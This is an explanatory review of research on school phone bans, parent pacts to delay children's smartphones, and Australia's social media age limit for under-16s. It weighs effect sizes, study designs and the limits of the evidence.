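Girls who were under a phone ban from the start of middle school had grade averages 0.08 standard deviations higher and maths exam scores 0.22 standard deviations higher. Boys' grades did not change. Bullying fell among both girls and boys. The gains in grades were largest for girls from poorer families and at schools where pupils handed in their phones or could not bring them at all.

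The maths result can't come from teachers marking generously, because outside examiners grade the exam. Girls' visits to specialists for psychological problems fell by almost 60%, yet the share of girls with any diagnosis or treatment for such problems did not change. A minority of girls in long treatment may account for many of the visits, so a few patients could strongly affect the average. Abrahamsson also thinks the bans probably did not change phone use after school, when teenagers do most of their scrolling, which makes such a large effect on mental health harder to explain.

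In the best-known English study, Beland and Murphy (2016) found that exam results improved after schools banned phones, mainly among low-achieving pupils. But the study covers 2001 to 2011, when few pupils had smartphones, so it is better evidence about texting in class than about smartphone apps such as TikTok.

Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) did a similar study of Swedish ninth-graders and found no effect. They had only school averages, which could hide a gain among weaker pupils, the group that had benefited in England. Saffer notes that Swedish bans became much more common after 2015, and the data end in 2017 or 2018, so the researchers could follow many schools for only a short time after their bans.

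Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella (2022) compared Spanish regions and found that bullying fell in both regions that banned phones, and that scores in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, rose in one. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) puts the gain at nearly a year of learning in science. Because only two regions introduced bans, other changes in their schools at the same time could look like effects of the bans, so this figure deserves little weight.

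### SMART Schools

Campaigners against bans often cite the British SMART Schools study. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools. Twenty schools banned recreational phone use, and ten allowed it at least at certain times or in certain places. The researchers compared the schools at one point in time, so they could not tell what the pupils were like before a ban.

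Pupils at the schools with bans scored 0.48 points lower on the Warwick–Edinburgh wellbeing scale, but the margin of error ran from 2.05 points lower to 1.06 higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The team also found no differences in anxiety, depression, sleep, exercise, classroom behaviour, attainment or problematic social media use. Sixteen of the 20 schools with bans only required pupils to keep their phones switched off in their bags. Pupils at the four that put phones out of reach did no better, but four schools are too few to support a firm conclusion.

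Goodyear and colleagues designed the study to detect a three-point difference in wellbeing. Judging by their own figures, no school ban could have produced one. Each extra hour of weekday phone use was associated with a wellbeing score 0.53 points lower, and pupils at schools with bans used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day. Even if phone use caused the entire association, and pupils never made up the time after school, wellbeing would rise by only about 0.36 points. A three-point gain would require cutting phone use by more than five and a half hours a day, and pupils in the sample typically used their phones for four to six hours a day in total.

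SMART Schools is therefore good evidence that a ban does not greatly improve teenagers' mental health. It can't show whether phones harm teenagers, or whether a ban brings a small benefit.

### A randomised trial in India

KQED reports that researchers have attempted only one randomised trial of a phone ban, because such experiments are hard to enforce in schools. Alp Sungu, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen ran it for a semester in 2024 at ten Indian colleges with nearly 17,000 students, according to Wharton's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades*. In some classes, students gave up their phones at the start of the lesson.

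Grades were 0.086 standard deviations higher when students gave up their phones. The gain was 0.161 among students with weaker earlier grades, according to Silicon Canals. Wellbeing, motivation, overall digital use and online harassment did not change significantly.

The small size of the effect on grades is no evidence that it isn't real, because whether a result is noise also depends on its margin of error. *Did a Large Study Really Provide a "Ringing Endorsement"*, from the Substack newsletter grimoiremanor, dismisses the effect as so small that it is "likely statistical noise". If the team had randomised 17,000 students individually, chance would almost never produce a gap of 0.086. They did not randomise individuals, which makes the margin of error wider.

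The trial is the best evidence that taking phones away in class can improve grades. It is weaker evidence about a school for twelve-year-olds, because the participants were adult college students and their phones were taken away only during lessons.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the effects on learning into standard deviations. For Florida, I converted percentiles, assuming a pupil near the middle of the range.

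| | Pupils | Where the phones were | Effect on grades or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | College students | Collected in class | 0.086 |
| Norway | Girls, about 13 to 16 | Varied by school | 0.08 (grades), 0.22 (maths exam) |
| Norway | Boys, about 13 to 16 | Varied by school | No effect on grades |
| Florida, second year | Grades 3 to 10 | In bags all day | About 0.03 |
| US pouch study | High schools | In pouches | 0.024 (maths) |
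| US pouch study | Middle schools | In pouches | −0.012 |
| Burland and colleagues | Individual US pupils | In pouches | 0.01 a year |
| Sweden | Ninth grade | Varied by school | None found |

Age explains some of the pattern. Older pupils use phones more, so a ban removes more distraction. In an American survey that Allcott and colleagues cite, 72% of high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem, compared with 33% of middle school teachers. Norwegian middle schools are consistent with this explanation because their pupils are as old as those at the end of American middle school and the start of high school.

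Older pupils may also lose more from a ban. LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) describes a study in which phones improved learning when teachers built them into lessons. This supports letting teachers make exceptions, but has little bearing on whether to allow phones at lunch.

Enforcement probably matters more than the strictness of the written rule. In Norway, schools with the strictest rules had the largest gains in grades, but Florida's out-of-sight rule did at least as well as pouches did nationally. Of the American schools that switched to pouches and appeared in the teacher survey, 62% had already required pupils to keep phones out of sight, yet teachers at pouch schools recalled 61% of pupils using phones in class before the switch. In Florida, where pupils risked suspension under the same kind of rule, phone signals from pupils fell by about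 two-thirds in the first two months.

Laptops may explain why newer studies find smaller effects. A Norwegian girl whose school banned phones in 2014 may have had no other screen within reach, whereas many American pupils now have a school laptop open in front of them. Nobody has tested this directly. Among schools that lock phones in pouches, comparing those that allow open internet access on laptops with those that don't would be a good start.

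Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Course grades may respond to a ban more than standardised tests do, because grades can reward attendance and homework as well as knowledge. In Chile, classroom restrictions modestly reduced phone use among eighth-graders (Shi and Villarroel, in *The Consequences of Cellphone Restrictions in Classrooms*), but Allcott and colleagues report that test scores did not measurably improve. However, a citywide ban in Rio de Janeiro raised standardised scores, and the Norwegian bans raised girls' scores on a standardised maths exam, so the type of test can't fully explain why results differ.

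Short studies also measure schools at the most difficult stage of a ban, since both American studies of discipline found that problems came mainly in the first year. Most of the bans in SMART Schools were only one or two years old.

For a school deciding now, the two national American studies deserve the most weight because they are recent and very large. They suggest an average test-score gain of between zero and 0.01 standard deviations a year. Larger gains for weaker students are plausible because studies in both England and India found them, but the pouch study found no clear difference between richer and poorer schools.

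### Flat scores and satisfied teachers

Schools have reasons to remove phones besides raising test scores. The Florida district, for example, wanted to stop pupils filming each other without permission, which test scores don't measure. Critics who say bans have failed because scores have not risen are right that a ban won't reverse the long decline in American scores. But a ban that leaves scores unchanged may still be worth having if it makes school more pleasant and its drawbacks, including the extra suspensions, are small. *School smartphone bans save time but don't improve student mental health* (Setionago, 2026) describes a later analysis, which suggests that restrictive rules in English schools may save staff time.

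Supporters point out that teachers see less distraction. After schools adopted pouches, the share of teachers satisfied with the phone policy rose from 26% to 75%, twice the rise at other schools. This is good evidence that teachers' working lives improved, but weaker evidence that pupils paid more attention, because teachers can spot a phone more easily than they can tell when a pupil is daydreaming. Pupils at the pouch schools did not rate their own attention any higher, though attention there was already following a different trend from other schools before the pouches were introduced.

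In the Indian trial, students' grades improved, and Wharton reports calmer classrooms. But the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025) adds that observers found students more distracted without their phones, possibly because they missed checking them.

According to the Gallup survey, pupils tend to oppose pouches and parents tend to support them. Experience may change some minds, since Indian students who had been through a ban became more supportive of it, according to UMPI's *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance*.

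### When the phone comes back at three o'clock

School hours account for only a small part of teenagers' phone use. A cut of 40 minutes on each of about 190 school days averages roughly 20 minutes a day over the year, while pupils in SMART Schools typically used their phones for four to six hours a day.

Pupils may also make up the lost time in the evening. In SMART Schools, total weekday phone use differed by less than a minute between schools with and without bans, though the margin of error runs from about half an hour less to half an hour more. The pupils at schools with bans may also have been heavier users to begin with, in which case the bans may have reduced their weekday total. At weekends, when no school rule applied, they used their phones about 35 minutes more than the others, although that gap could be due to chance.

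Saffer's American data leave it uncertain whether pupils make up the lost screen time in the evening. The May 2026 version of the paper uses parents' reports up to 2024 and finds no clear fall in screen time, but only three states had bans by then and the estimates are imprecise. Another version, with newer data from a period when 21 states enforced bans, finds that pupils did not shift the lost screen time to after school. Neither version finds an improvement in mental health. Even if pupils don't make up the time, the reduction is too small to expect a large effect on mood.

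A ban also doesn't change the persuasive design of apps. A Snapchat streak needs only one picture a day, which a pupil can send on the bus. Notifications that arrived during lessons are waiting when she unlocks the pouch, and the feed is still endless at midnight. University of Birmingham's *School phone bans or not* describes a follow-up to SMART Schools in which pupils' digital lives affected the school day whether or not their school had a ban.

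A school can take everyone offline at the same time better than a family can, so that no pupil misses out alone. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the pouch researchers, suggests in Zaske's article that pupils may talk and play more when nobody has a phone, and that this could explain the later rise in wellbeing. If he is right, rules that cover lunch and breaks should work better than rules for lessons only, but no study here has compared the two directly.

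Schools can also block social media on the internet access they provide. Florida's law requires districts to do this, except when a teacher directs pupils to use social media for a lesson. Without a block, pupils can use social media on a laptop instead of a phone.

Unless children get smartphones later or the law sets a minimum age for the apps, the rest depends on what happens at home. Even if a school ban until 3pm were combined with the 9pm curfew that most families in the British government's pilots managed to keep, pupils would still have six hours in between, enough for all of a typical pupil's daily phone use.

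## Evidence on parents who agree together to delay smartphones

In a parent pact, families at one school jointly pledge to delay giving their children smartphones. Unlike school phone bans, pacts also cover evenings and weekends. At least one English primary school has used a pact to get smartphone ownership in its oldest year group almost to zero. Whether pacts improve children's health is less certain. The only large study found fewer recorded mental health needs where many parents had signed, but the difference looks too big, and appeared too soon, for delayed phones to explain all of it.

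### Why families give in one at a time

In an invented example, giving a ten-year-old a smartphone does the family 4 points of harm, through lost sleep and arguments. Going without one does no harm if no classmate has a phone. As more classmates get one, the child misses more group chats and plans, and the harm rises to 10 points when everyone else has a phone.

| | No classmates have phones | Half have phones | All have phones |
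|---|---|---|---|
| Family waits | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Family buys a phone | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A family does best by waiting if no other child in the class has a phone. Once more than 40% of the class has one, each remaining family does better by buying, until every child has a phone and every family is 4 points worse off than if all had waited. Families would all give up the phones if the others did, but none would gain by doing so alone.

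Some parents want to be able to reach a child who walks home alone, and would buy a phone even if no one else in the class had one.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions about quitting TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. Students first named the price they would need to leave on their own, then the price they would need if the team also offered the other participants at their university money to leave. Third, they considered a single decision that would make all participants leave, themselves included, and said whether they would pay for it or need to be paid to accept it.

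*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same team, gives these averages for current users. Its price for leaving TikTok on one's own is slightly below the $59 in the first version of the study.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| Leaving when others also get an offer | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
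| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

To make the third question realistic, the team told students that the mass departure would go ahead if it could recruit two-thirds of the students at their university, according to the 2023 working paper of the same name. Students put the chance of reaching that target at about 45% for Instagram. The team also asked about map apps, which people can use or ignore without affecting their friends. Students still valued map apps when the question covered everyone, so the wording of the question alone doesn't explain the reversal.

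Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users would rather everyone left the app, compared with only 46% of Instagram users. The participants were also adults choosing for themselves, and a ten-year-old may not share her parents' wish to be free of the app. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

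The middle row matters most for parents. When students knew that others would also get an offer to leave, they asked for 29% less to leave TikTok and 21% less to leave Instagram, but they still wanted to be paid. They would pay to leave only if the decision covered everyone. A voluntary pact lies somewhere between these two cases, since a family that signs can't be sure how many others will sign or keep their word.

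### How pledges try to provide that assurance

The American pledge Wait Until 8th asks parents not to give their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, when they are 13 or 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed, so no parent has to commit alone. Signatures are anonymous until then, and afterwards the signers receive each other's names, according to Wait Until 8th's *Frequently Asked Questions*. By its own count, more than 155,000 parents have signed.

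Ten families may still be too few. If ten families in a grade of 100 children sign, up to 90% of the children could have phones, well past the tipping point in the example. The threshold makes more sense if the ten include the child's close friends, because she would miss their plans if they had phones and she didn't.

Smartphone Free Childhood, a British campaign, asks parents to delay smartphones until age 14 and social media until 16. Parents can see how many others in their child's class and school have signed its Parent Pact, which has no minimum number of signatures. In the Irish town of Greystones, the *Smart Device Voluntary Code* gives parents the percentage who have signed in each class, without names, so they have an answer for a child who says everyone else has a phone.

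Nobody enforces these pledges, but they may help parents hold firm at home. One American mother told a reporter that signing "totally takes the pressure off of us as parents", because she could point to a commitment made with the community (The Star's *Sign right here* (2024)).

The pledges cover only smartphones. Wait Until 8th permits basic phones and smartwatches, and considers tablets far less of a problem because people don't carry them in their pockets. That is reasonable, but a child can also watch an endless feed on a tablet.

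### From 75% to 12% in a year

In May 2024, the heads of 33 of the 36 primary schools in St Albans, north of London, banned phones on their premises and wrote jointly to parents, asking them not to give their children smartphones until 14 (Smartphone Free Childhood's *Cunningham Hill Infant and Junior Schools, St Albans*). At Cunningham Hill, the best-known of these schools, a parent in every year group kept other parents informed and encouraged them to stick to the plan.

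Smartphone ownership in Year 6, the final year of primary school, fell there from 75% to 12% within a year. The head later reported 3% for the next Year 6, compared with about 73% nationally. *When we saw how damaging social media was for our pupils* (Bancroft, 2025) gives slightly different figures for the first year, 68% and 7%. The junior school's enrolment suggests about 60 pupils in a year group, so a fall from 75% to 12% means roughly 45 children had a smartphone one year and seven the next. The school ran the surveys itself, and a few families may have been reluctant to admit to a phone, but that could hardly explain such a large drop.

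Staff reported better attention, more play and far fewer complaints about WhatsApp. The drop in complaints is easy to believe because the children were no longer in the old chat groups, some of which had about 90 members. The other changes are harder to judge because there was no comparison school, and the staff had campaigned for the policy and expected it to work.

Other schools sent home the same letter with much less success. By June 2026, registrations for the Parent Pact were 38% to 40% of enrolment at three St Albans schools and zero at two others, with a median of about 11%. In one part of Cambridge where heads also acted together, the median was under 5%. Organisers say that a school gets many registrations when at least one motivated parent promotes the pact, and that campaigns stall when other parents feel judged.

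### The comparison of 329 schools

In *Smartphones and children's mental health* (2026), Veramendi, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, used this uneven spread to estimate how the pact affects children. Veramendi selected the 329 English state primary schools where at least 20% of families had signed up by June 2026. In about 12,000 schools, fewer than 5% had.

The two groups of schools were very different to begin with. In the high-uptake schools, 10.5% of pupils qualified for free school meals, compared with 26% in the low-uptake ones. Veramendi therefore matched each high-uptake school to three low-uptake schools with similar mental health records, poverty and size, then compared how the two groups changed after February 2024, when Smartphone Free Childhood began.

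The first outcome was the number of pupils schools record as having social, emotional and mental health needs, a category that includes anxiety, conduct problems and ADHD. The second was the number of children in the surrounding neighbourhoods receiving a disability benefit for a psychiatric condition, based on claims decided by government officials rather than schools.

The table also includes placebo tests, which apply the same method to conditions that delaying a phone should not affect. If those had also fallen, something other than phones would probably be responsible.

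| | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Needs recorded by schools | −8.2% | −13.9% to −2.6% |
| Psychiatric disability claims, ages 5–15 | −6.0% | −9.4% to −2.7% |
| Claims, ages 5–10 | −8.7% | −13.4% to −4.1% |
| Claims, ages 11–15 | −3.9% | −7.8% to −0.1% |
| Behavioural claims, including ADHD | −10.3% | −15.4% to −5.1% |
| Placebo: autism recorded by schools | 0.5% | −6.0% to 7.0% |
| Placebo: developmental claims | −2.2% | −6.0% to 1.7% |
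| Placebo: adult depression | 0.6% | −0.4% to 1.5% |

The school result amounts to 2.9 fewer pupils with recorded needs per 1,000, or less than one child in a typical school of 280. Recorded needs were about 7% lower in the first year and 9% lower in the second, while disability claims were 4% lower and then 8% lower.

The estimated reductions were also larger where more parents had signed. Recorded needs were 2.9% lower in schools where at least 10% had signed and 24.9% lower where at least 40% had, though only 40 schools reached that level. The corresponding reductions in disability claims were 3.6% and 7.2%. When Veramendi compared only schools in the same district, recorded needs were 11.3% lower. He also tested 200 random sets of low-uptake neighbourhoods as if they had signed, and none showed a fall in claims as large as the real one.

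The age pattern fits the idea that phones matter, because most 11-year-olds already had one when the campaign began. But the margins of error for the two age groups overlap, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero in the comparison within districts.

### How much would each delayed phone have to do?

These figures average over all pupils, including those whose parents never signed and those who would not have had a phone anyway. Nationally, about a quarter of children aged five to seven own a smartphone, rising to four in ten at ages eight and nine and almost three-quarters in Year 6. The average across a whole primary school is roughly 40%.

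If a fifth of families in a school of 1,000 pupils sign the pact, it covers 200 children, of whom only about 80 would otherwise have had a phone. If nobody else benefits, delaying those 80 phones must account for the entire reduction of 2.9 pupils with recorded needs. Without the pact, about 36 of the 1,000 would have had such needs. For the delay to explain the whole reduction, a phone would have to raise a child's risk of having such needs from about 2.1% to 5.8%.

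The table repeats the calculation for larger shares of families. The last column converts the risks into a standardised effect size, assuming that children's difficulties are normally distributed and that schools record those whose difficulties exceed a fixed threshold.

| Families that delay | Phones delayed per 1,000 pupils | Risk without a phone | Risk with a phone | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
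| 20% | 80 | 2.1% | 5.8% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 120 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 240 | 3.1% | 4.3% | 0.15 |

An effect of 0.46 is hard to believe. It is several times the benefit adults got from cutting down on social media, and close to the result of the small Danish trial in which parents gave up their own phones too and then rated their children. The second row represents the study more fairly, since 116 of the 329 schools had passed 30%.

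Veramendi replies that registrations understate how many families delay. At Cunningham Hill, only 38% had registered by 2026, but smartphone ownership in Year 6 had fallen by more than four-fifths. If other schools followed that pattern, roughly the third row would apply, and 0.15 is within the range of the adult trials. But the study has no ownership figures for high-uptake schools in general, and Cunningham Hill is famous because it did unusually well.

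Benefits to children whose parents did not sign would also lower the required effect. Each family that waits makes waiting easier for the others, and a girl with a phone has less reason to stay inside using it when her friends are outside. Veramendi looked for spillovers to neighbouring schools, but not to non-signers at the same school. If the habit of waiting had spread to neighbouring schools, the comparison within districts should have shown a smaller effect, and it did not.

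Even the third row is too optimistic in one respect. The pact could mainly prevent new cases, because some children already had phones in February 2024 and those who receive support usually keep it for years. Veramendi calculates that new behavioural claims among 5- to 10-year-olds must have fallen by about 40%, and concludes that the true effect is probably much larger than the headline figure. The calculation could equally be a reason to doubt that figure. Only a little over a third of children that age would have had a smartphone, so even if every family in the neighbourhood had waited, owning one would have to nearly triple the risk of a new claim to explain a 40% fall.

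### The pact or the parents

Parents who organise a pact tend to organise other activities as well. In Alban City School's *Smartphone Free* group, parents work with the school on new initiatives and educating families. Cunningham Hill banned phones on site in the same month as the joint letter and has encouraged outdoor play. Its head also described assemblies and lessons about smartphones in The Independent. Matching schools on poverty and past records can't remove the effect of a parents' group formed in 2024.

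Veramendi argues that engaged parents could explain the results only if their influence began in 2024, worked mainly on younger children and did not affect the placebo conditions. The first two requirements are easy to meet, because the campaign brought these parents together and they were primary school parents. The rise with sign-ups does not distinguish between the explanations either, because schools with more signatures presumably have more engaged parents.

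Schools also have wide discretion over which needs they record. According to research Veramendi cites, differences between schools account for about two-thirds of the variation in whether similar children are identified as having special needs. A head who blames phones for bad behaviour might record fewer pupils as having special needs once the phones are gone. The autism placebo is a limited check on this, because emotional and behavioural needs are among the categories where schools have the most discretion.

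The disability claims answer this objection, but they still depend on parents, who fill in the claim form. Perhaps parents who have joined a campaign about phones and attention wait a little longer before applying for ADHD. That would lower behavioural claims and leave developmental claims unchanged, as in the data. There is no direct evidence for this, but the placebo tests can't exclude it.

The timing is a bigger problem, because the Parent Pact opened in September 2024, seven months after Veramendi starts counting its effects. Local groups had formed by then, and some families had no doubt begun to delay smartphones. But three of the four quarterly counts behind the 4% fall in disability claims for 2024 predate the pact.

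On Veramendi's figures, new behavioural claims make up about 30% of the caseload in a year. The four counts were taken on average four and a half months after the campaign began, when claims made since the start would have been about 11% of the total. If all psychiatric claims turned over at that rate, new claims would have had to drop by more than a third almost at once to make the caseload 4% lower. More likely, these neighbourhoods were already diverging before the campaign.

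One of the paper's own tests also gives some reason to doubt that the campaign reduced claims. When Veramendi moved the start date back to February 2022, two years before the campaign, claims appeared to fall by 1.2 per 1,000, compared with 3.0 at the real date. The margin of error for this false effect only just includes zero. The same test on school records showed no false effect.

The best evidence in the study comes from comparing behavioural with developmental claims in the same neighbourhood, which removes any trend the two share. Behavioural claims fell by 1.7 per 1,000 more than developmental claims (margin of error 0.3 to 3.1), with no sign of a fall at the false date. The equivalent comparison for school records shows a fall of 2.0, but its margin of error includes zero.

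Counting sign-ups in June 2026, after the last outcome data were collected, creates another problem. Veramendi considers the estimates conservative because some parents signed too late to have affected the results. That holds only if the results didn't affect who signed. A school where children seem to be thriving without phones will recruit parents more easily, and would then count as high-uptake partly because it had done well.

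The campaign supplied the sign-up data, but this matters less because the counts are public, the outcomes come from government records, and Veramendi reports that the campaign had no role in the analysis and that he received no outside funding.

Veramendi acknowledges a puzzle in the results when schools are split by wealth. Recorded needs fell mostly in the less affluent schools (13.7%, against 2.2% in the richer half), while disability claims fell more in the richer neighbourhoods (8.3% against 3.9%). If both outcomes measured the same improvement in children, the larger falls should appear in roughly the same places.

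The study makes some benefit to primary school children more plausible, but the size is very uncertain, and part of the estimate probably reflects the kind of parents who sign. Veramendi therefore claims too much in writing that the findings give parents causal evidence for delaying a first smartphone. The campaign could find out more by offering organisers' help to a random half of the schools where a parent wants to start a group, and surveying phone ownership in all of them.

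### Whether families hold out

The pact may become harder to keep at secondary school. Nationally, 89% of 11-year-olds own a smartphone. In the payoff example, a child who moves from a class with almost no phones to one where nearly everyone has one faces a loss of about 9 points, and her parents are in the same position as before the pact. In 2025 the parents organising in St Albans hoped to lobby the heads of local secondary schools, presumably for this reason. There are no published figures yet on how many of Cunningham Hill's pupils still had no smartphone at 13.

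*Wait Until 8th?* (Stern, 2026) describes interviews with 20 American mothers who first heard of the pledge in 2018, when their children were in third grade. Only some had signed it. Several waited until eighth grade or later. Others gave in earlier, but usually with a phone that had few apps and no social media. The mothers valued the pledge's support, but they based their decisions on their own child, and the shared deadline was hard to keep.

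Stern's interviews with twenty mothers who first encountered the pledge at one elementary school can't show how often pledges fail. But they reveal a problem for any study that counts smartphones, because such a study would treat a locked-down phone the same as an unrestricted one. Stern also found that parents used the waiting years to talk with their children about what they would expect later. She suggests that communities agree to have those conversations rather than agree on an age, but nobody has tested this approach.

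Greystones, Ireland, has gone further than most places in making it normal to delay smartphones. The initiative began when a head teacher, Rachel Harper, approached other principals about anxiety among older pupils, and it grew into a voluntary code across eight primary schools (The Irish Times' *‘You don’t need a smartphone to be cool’* (2026)). In 2023, 70% of parents agreed not to buy their children a smart device before secondary school. Irish firstborns get a smartphone at about nine on average, so many families would be delaying by around three years.

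Three years later, parents said the pressure to buy a phone during primary school had almost disappeared (The Star, *An Irish village lifts together to free children from phones*, 2026). A teacher found her pupils more alert in the mornings, and Harper said children were playing outdoors more. This is good evidence that a town can change what parents expect of each other. It is weak evidence about the children's health, because the town also ran workshops and phone-free events, and the reports include no before-and-after measurements or data from a comparison town.

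Ireland's Anti-Bullying Centre notes a lack of Irish research on whether voluntary schemes like this help or harm pupils. Similar pledges exist in Spain, Australia and parts of the United States, but Veramendi knows of no earlier study that estimates the effect of a coordinated delay.

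## Evaluations of legal age limits and gaming curfews

Families often say that limits would hold if they applied to everyone. A law should test this claim because it covers every child at once, whereas a pact to delay smartphones depends on parents trusting each other to keep it. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is the most closely studied attempt. Within three months, about one in eight children had lost all their accounts on the restricted platforms, but most of those children still used them. South Korea and China had earlier limited online gaming by law, and many children there got around the limits by posing as adults.

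### What the Australian law requires

The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. They must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts, but each platform chooses how to check ages. Children and parents face no penalties, and children may still watch whatever a platform shows without a login.

The law therefore removes only some persuasive features. A child without a Snapchat account has no streaks to keep up, but YouTube still recommends videos and automatically plays the next one.

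### Fewer accounts, almost the same use

The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the law, is also evaluating it, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as academic partner. It surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, just before the law took effect. In March and April 2026 it surveyed 1,021 of the children again, 803 of whom were still under 16. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) presents the results of this three-month follow-up.

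The table shows the share of these 803 children before the law and three months after it, with the difference in the last column.

| | Used it and had own account | Used it in past four weeks | Used it without own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% to 23.3% | 78.0% to 73.6% | 44.8% to 50.3% |
| TikTok | 28.2% to 21.7% | 35.8% to 34.6% | 7.6% to 12.9% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% to 23.3% | 31.5% to 27.9% | 2.9% to 4.6% |
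| Instagram | 21.6% to 19.3% | 26.4% to 25.5% | 4.8% to 6.2% |
| Any restricted platform | 52.4% to 42.1% | 85.9% to 81.5% | 33.5% to 39.4% |

On TikTok, most of the fall in account holding was matched by a rise in use without an account of one's own, for example as a guest or through a sibling's account. The same happened across the platforms overall. About 13% of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards, and roughly three-quarters of them still used at least one of the platforms. Another 5% had no account before the law but had one afterwards.

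The survey has no comparison group. Children usually open more accounts as they get older, so the law may have prevented some accounts without this showing in the survey. But some children may have been reluctant to admit to accounts they aren't supposed to have under the law. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports separate data, published in August, in which teenagers' TikTok use fell by one percentage point, close to the survey's figure.

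AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, platforms had removed more than five million under-16s' accounts by June. That total presumably includes many duplicate and abandoned accounts, because Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and about half of them had an account to begin with.

Children used social media about as often as before. The share who messaged daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of AI chatbots didn't clearly change. Wellbeing and signs of problematic use hardly changed, and 65.4% of the children thought the law had not affected them at all.

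### Parents who no longer knew

Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The rise appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12.

Children may have begun hiding their use, or parents may have assumed that the law had ended it, and the survey doesn't show which. The second is more worrying for anyone who hopes the law will support household rules, because parents who think the platform has closed their child's account have no reason to ask about it.

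Some attitudes moved in the direction the government wanted. The share of children who said that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. Both changes could make household rules easier to keep. But about three-quarters of children still thought, correctly, that most of their peers used social media.

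### How the accounts survived

Half of the children who still had an account (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. For 37.1%, the account listed an age of 16 or over, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Smaller groups had used tricks such as make-up or someone else's ID (12.0%), got help from a parent (10.9%), opened a new account after losing one (8.5%) or used a VPN, which hides the country a person is connecting from (7.4%). Children could give more than one reason.

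The regulator concludes that the platforms are mainly to blame. It has an interest in that conclusion because it is preparing to sue several of them, but the children's answers support it. Only the false birth dates are ambiguous, because the child evaded the rule and the platform accepted a date that the regulator had warned it not to rely on. Many children may also have entered these dates before the law existed, to get past the platforms' earlier minimum age of 13.

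### Evidence from around the sixteenth birthday

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) at the University of Newcastle in Australia tried to create the missing comparison group in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. They followed 408 adolescents, aged 12 to 16 at the start, and used a regression discontinuity design, comparing those just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be nearly identical except that the law restricts only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would be the law's effect.

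Barnes and colleagues found no clear jump, but their study had little chance of detecting one. The estimate for daily use relied on only 49 adolescents just under the limit and 38 just over it. The estimated effect was five percentage points, with a margin of error from 92 points lower to 83 points higher, a range compatible with almost any effect. They had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points.

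A simpler reading of their data suggests that the law had an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A difference-in-differences comparison would put the effect at about 17 percentage points. But only 100 participants were in the older group, so that estimate could be off by more than ten points in either direction. The younger teenagers also had more reason to understate their use.

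Comparing fifteen-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds also has a drawback that a bigger sample wouldn't fix, because the two groups share classes and friends. If the law made social media less attractive to a whole class, both groups would use it less, and the comparison wouldn't detect the collective effect that families hope for.

### Two out of three friends

*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Australian teenagers taken about four months after the country's ban began. About 25% of those aged 14 and 15 were complying. On average, teenagers said they would need two out of three peers to comply before they did. Two months later, compliance had fallen to about 5%.

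Max Planck Society's *Social media* adds that half the teenagers in the June survey had left at least one banned platform and then gone back. Asked earlier about status, 45% said that those who quit were seen as less popular, and 4% said more popular. The researchers also note that teenagers who stayed had more Instagram followers than those who left (366 against 201), but people who use Instagram more collect more followers, so this is weak evidence of who was popular in the first place.

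The fall from 25% to 5% is very steep for two months. It also appeared among the 93 teenagers surveyed both times, so a change in the sample is a less likely explanation, but that is a small group. The regulator's later surveys, planned for June and July 2026, November and December, and finally the end of 2027, should show whether the fall is real.

If the finding holds, it partly supports what families say. Teenagers seem to base their decision on what others do, and most who tried to quit when only a minority were quitting gave up the attempt. But the two-thirds threshold comes from answers to a hypothetical question, and Australia has not come near it.

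### Why three months of weak checks can't settle it

The evaluation was designed to measure what happens when children lose their accounts, but most children kept theirs. Only about 3% went from having an account to not using any of the platforms. If each of them gained 0.2 standard deviations in wellbeing, a generous estimate from the adult trials, the average for all children would rise by 0.006 standard deviations. A survey of 803 children probably couldn't detect a change much smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, so one would expect flat wellbeing scores whether or not social media harms children.

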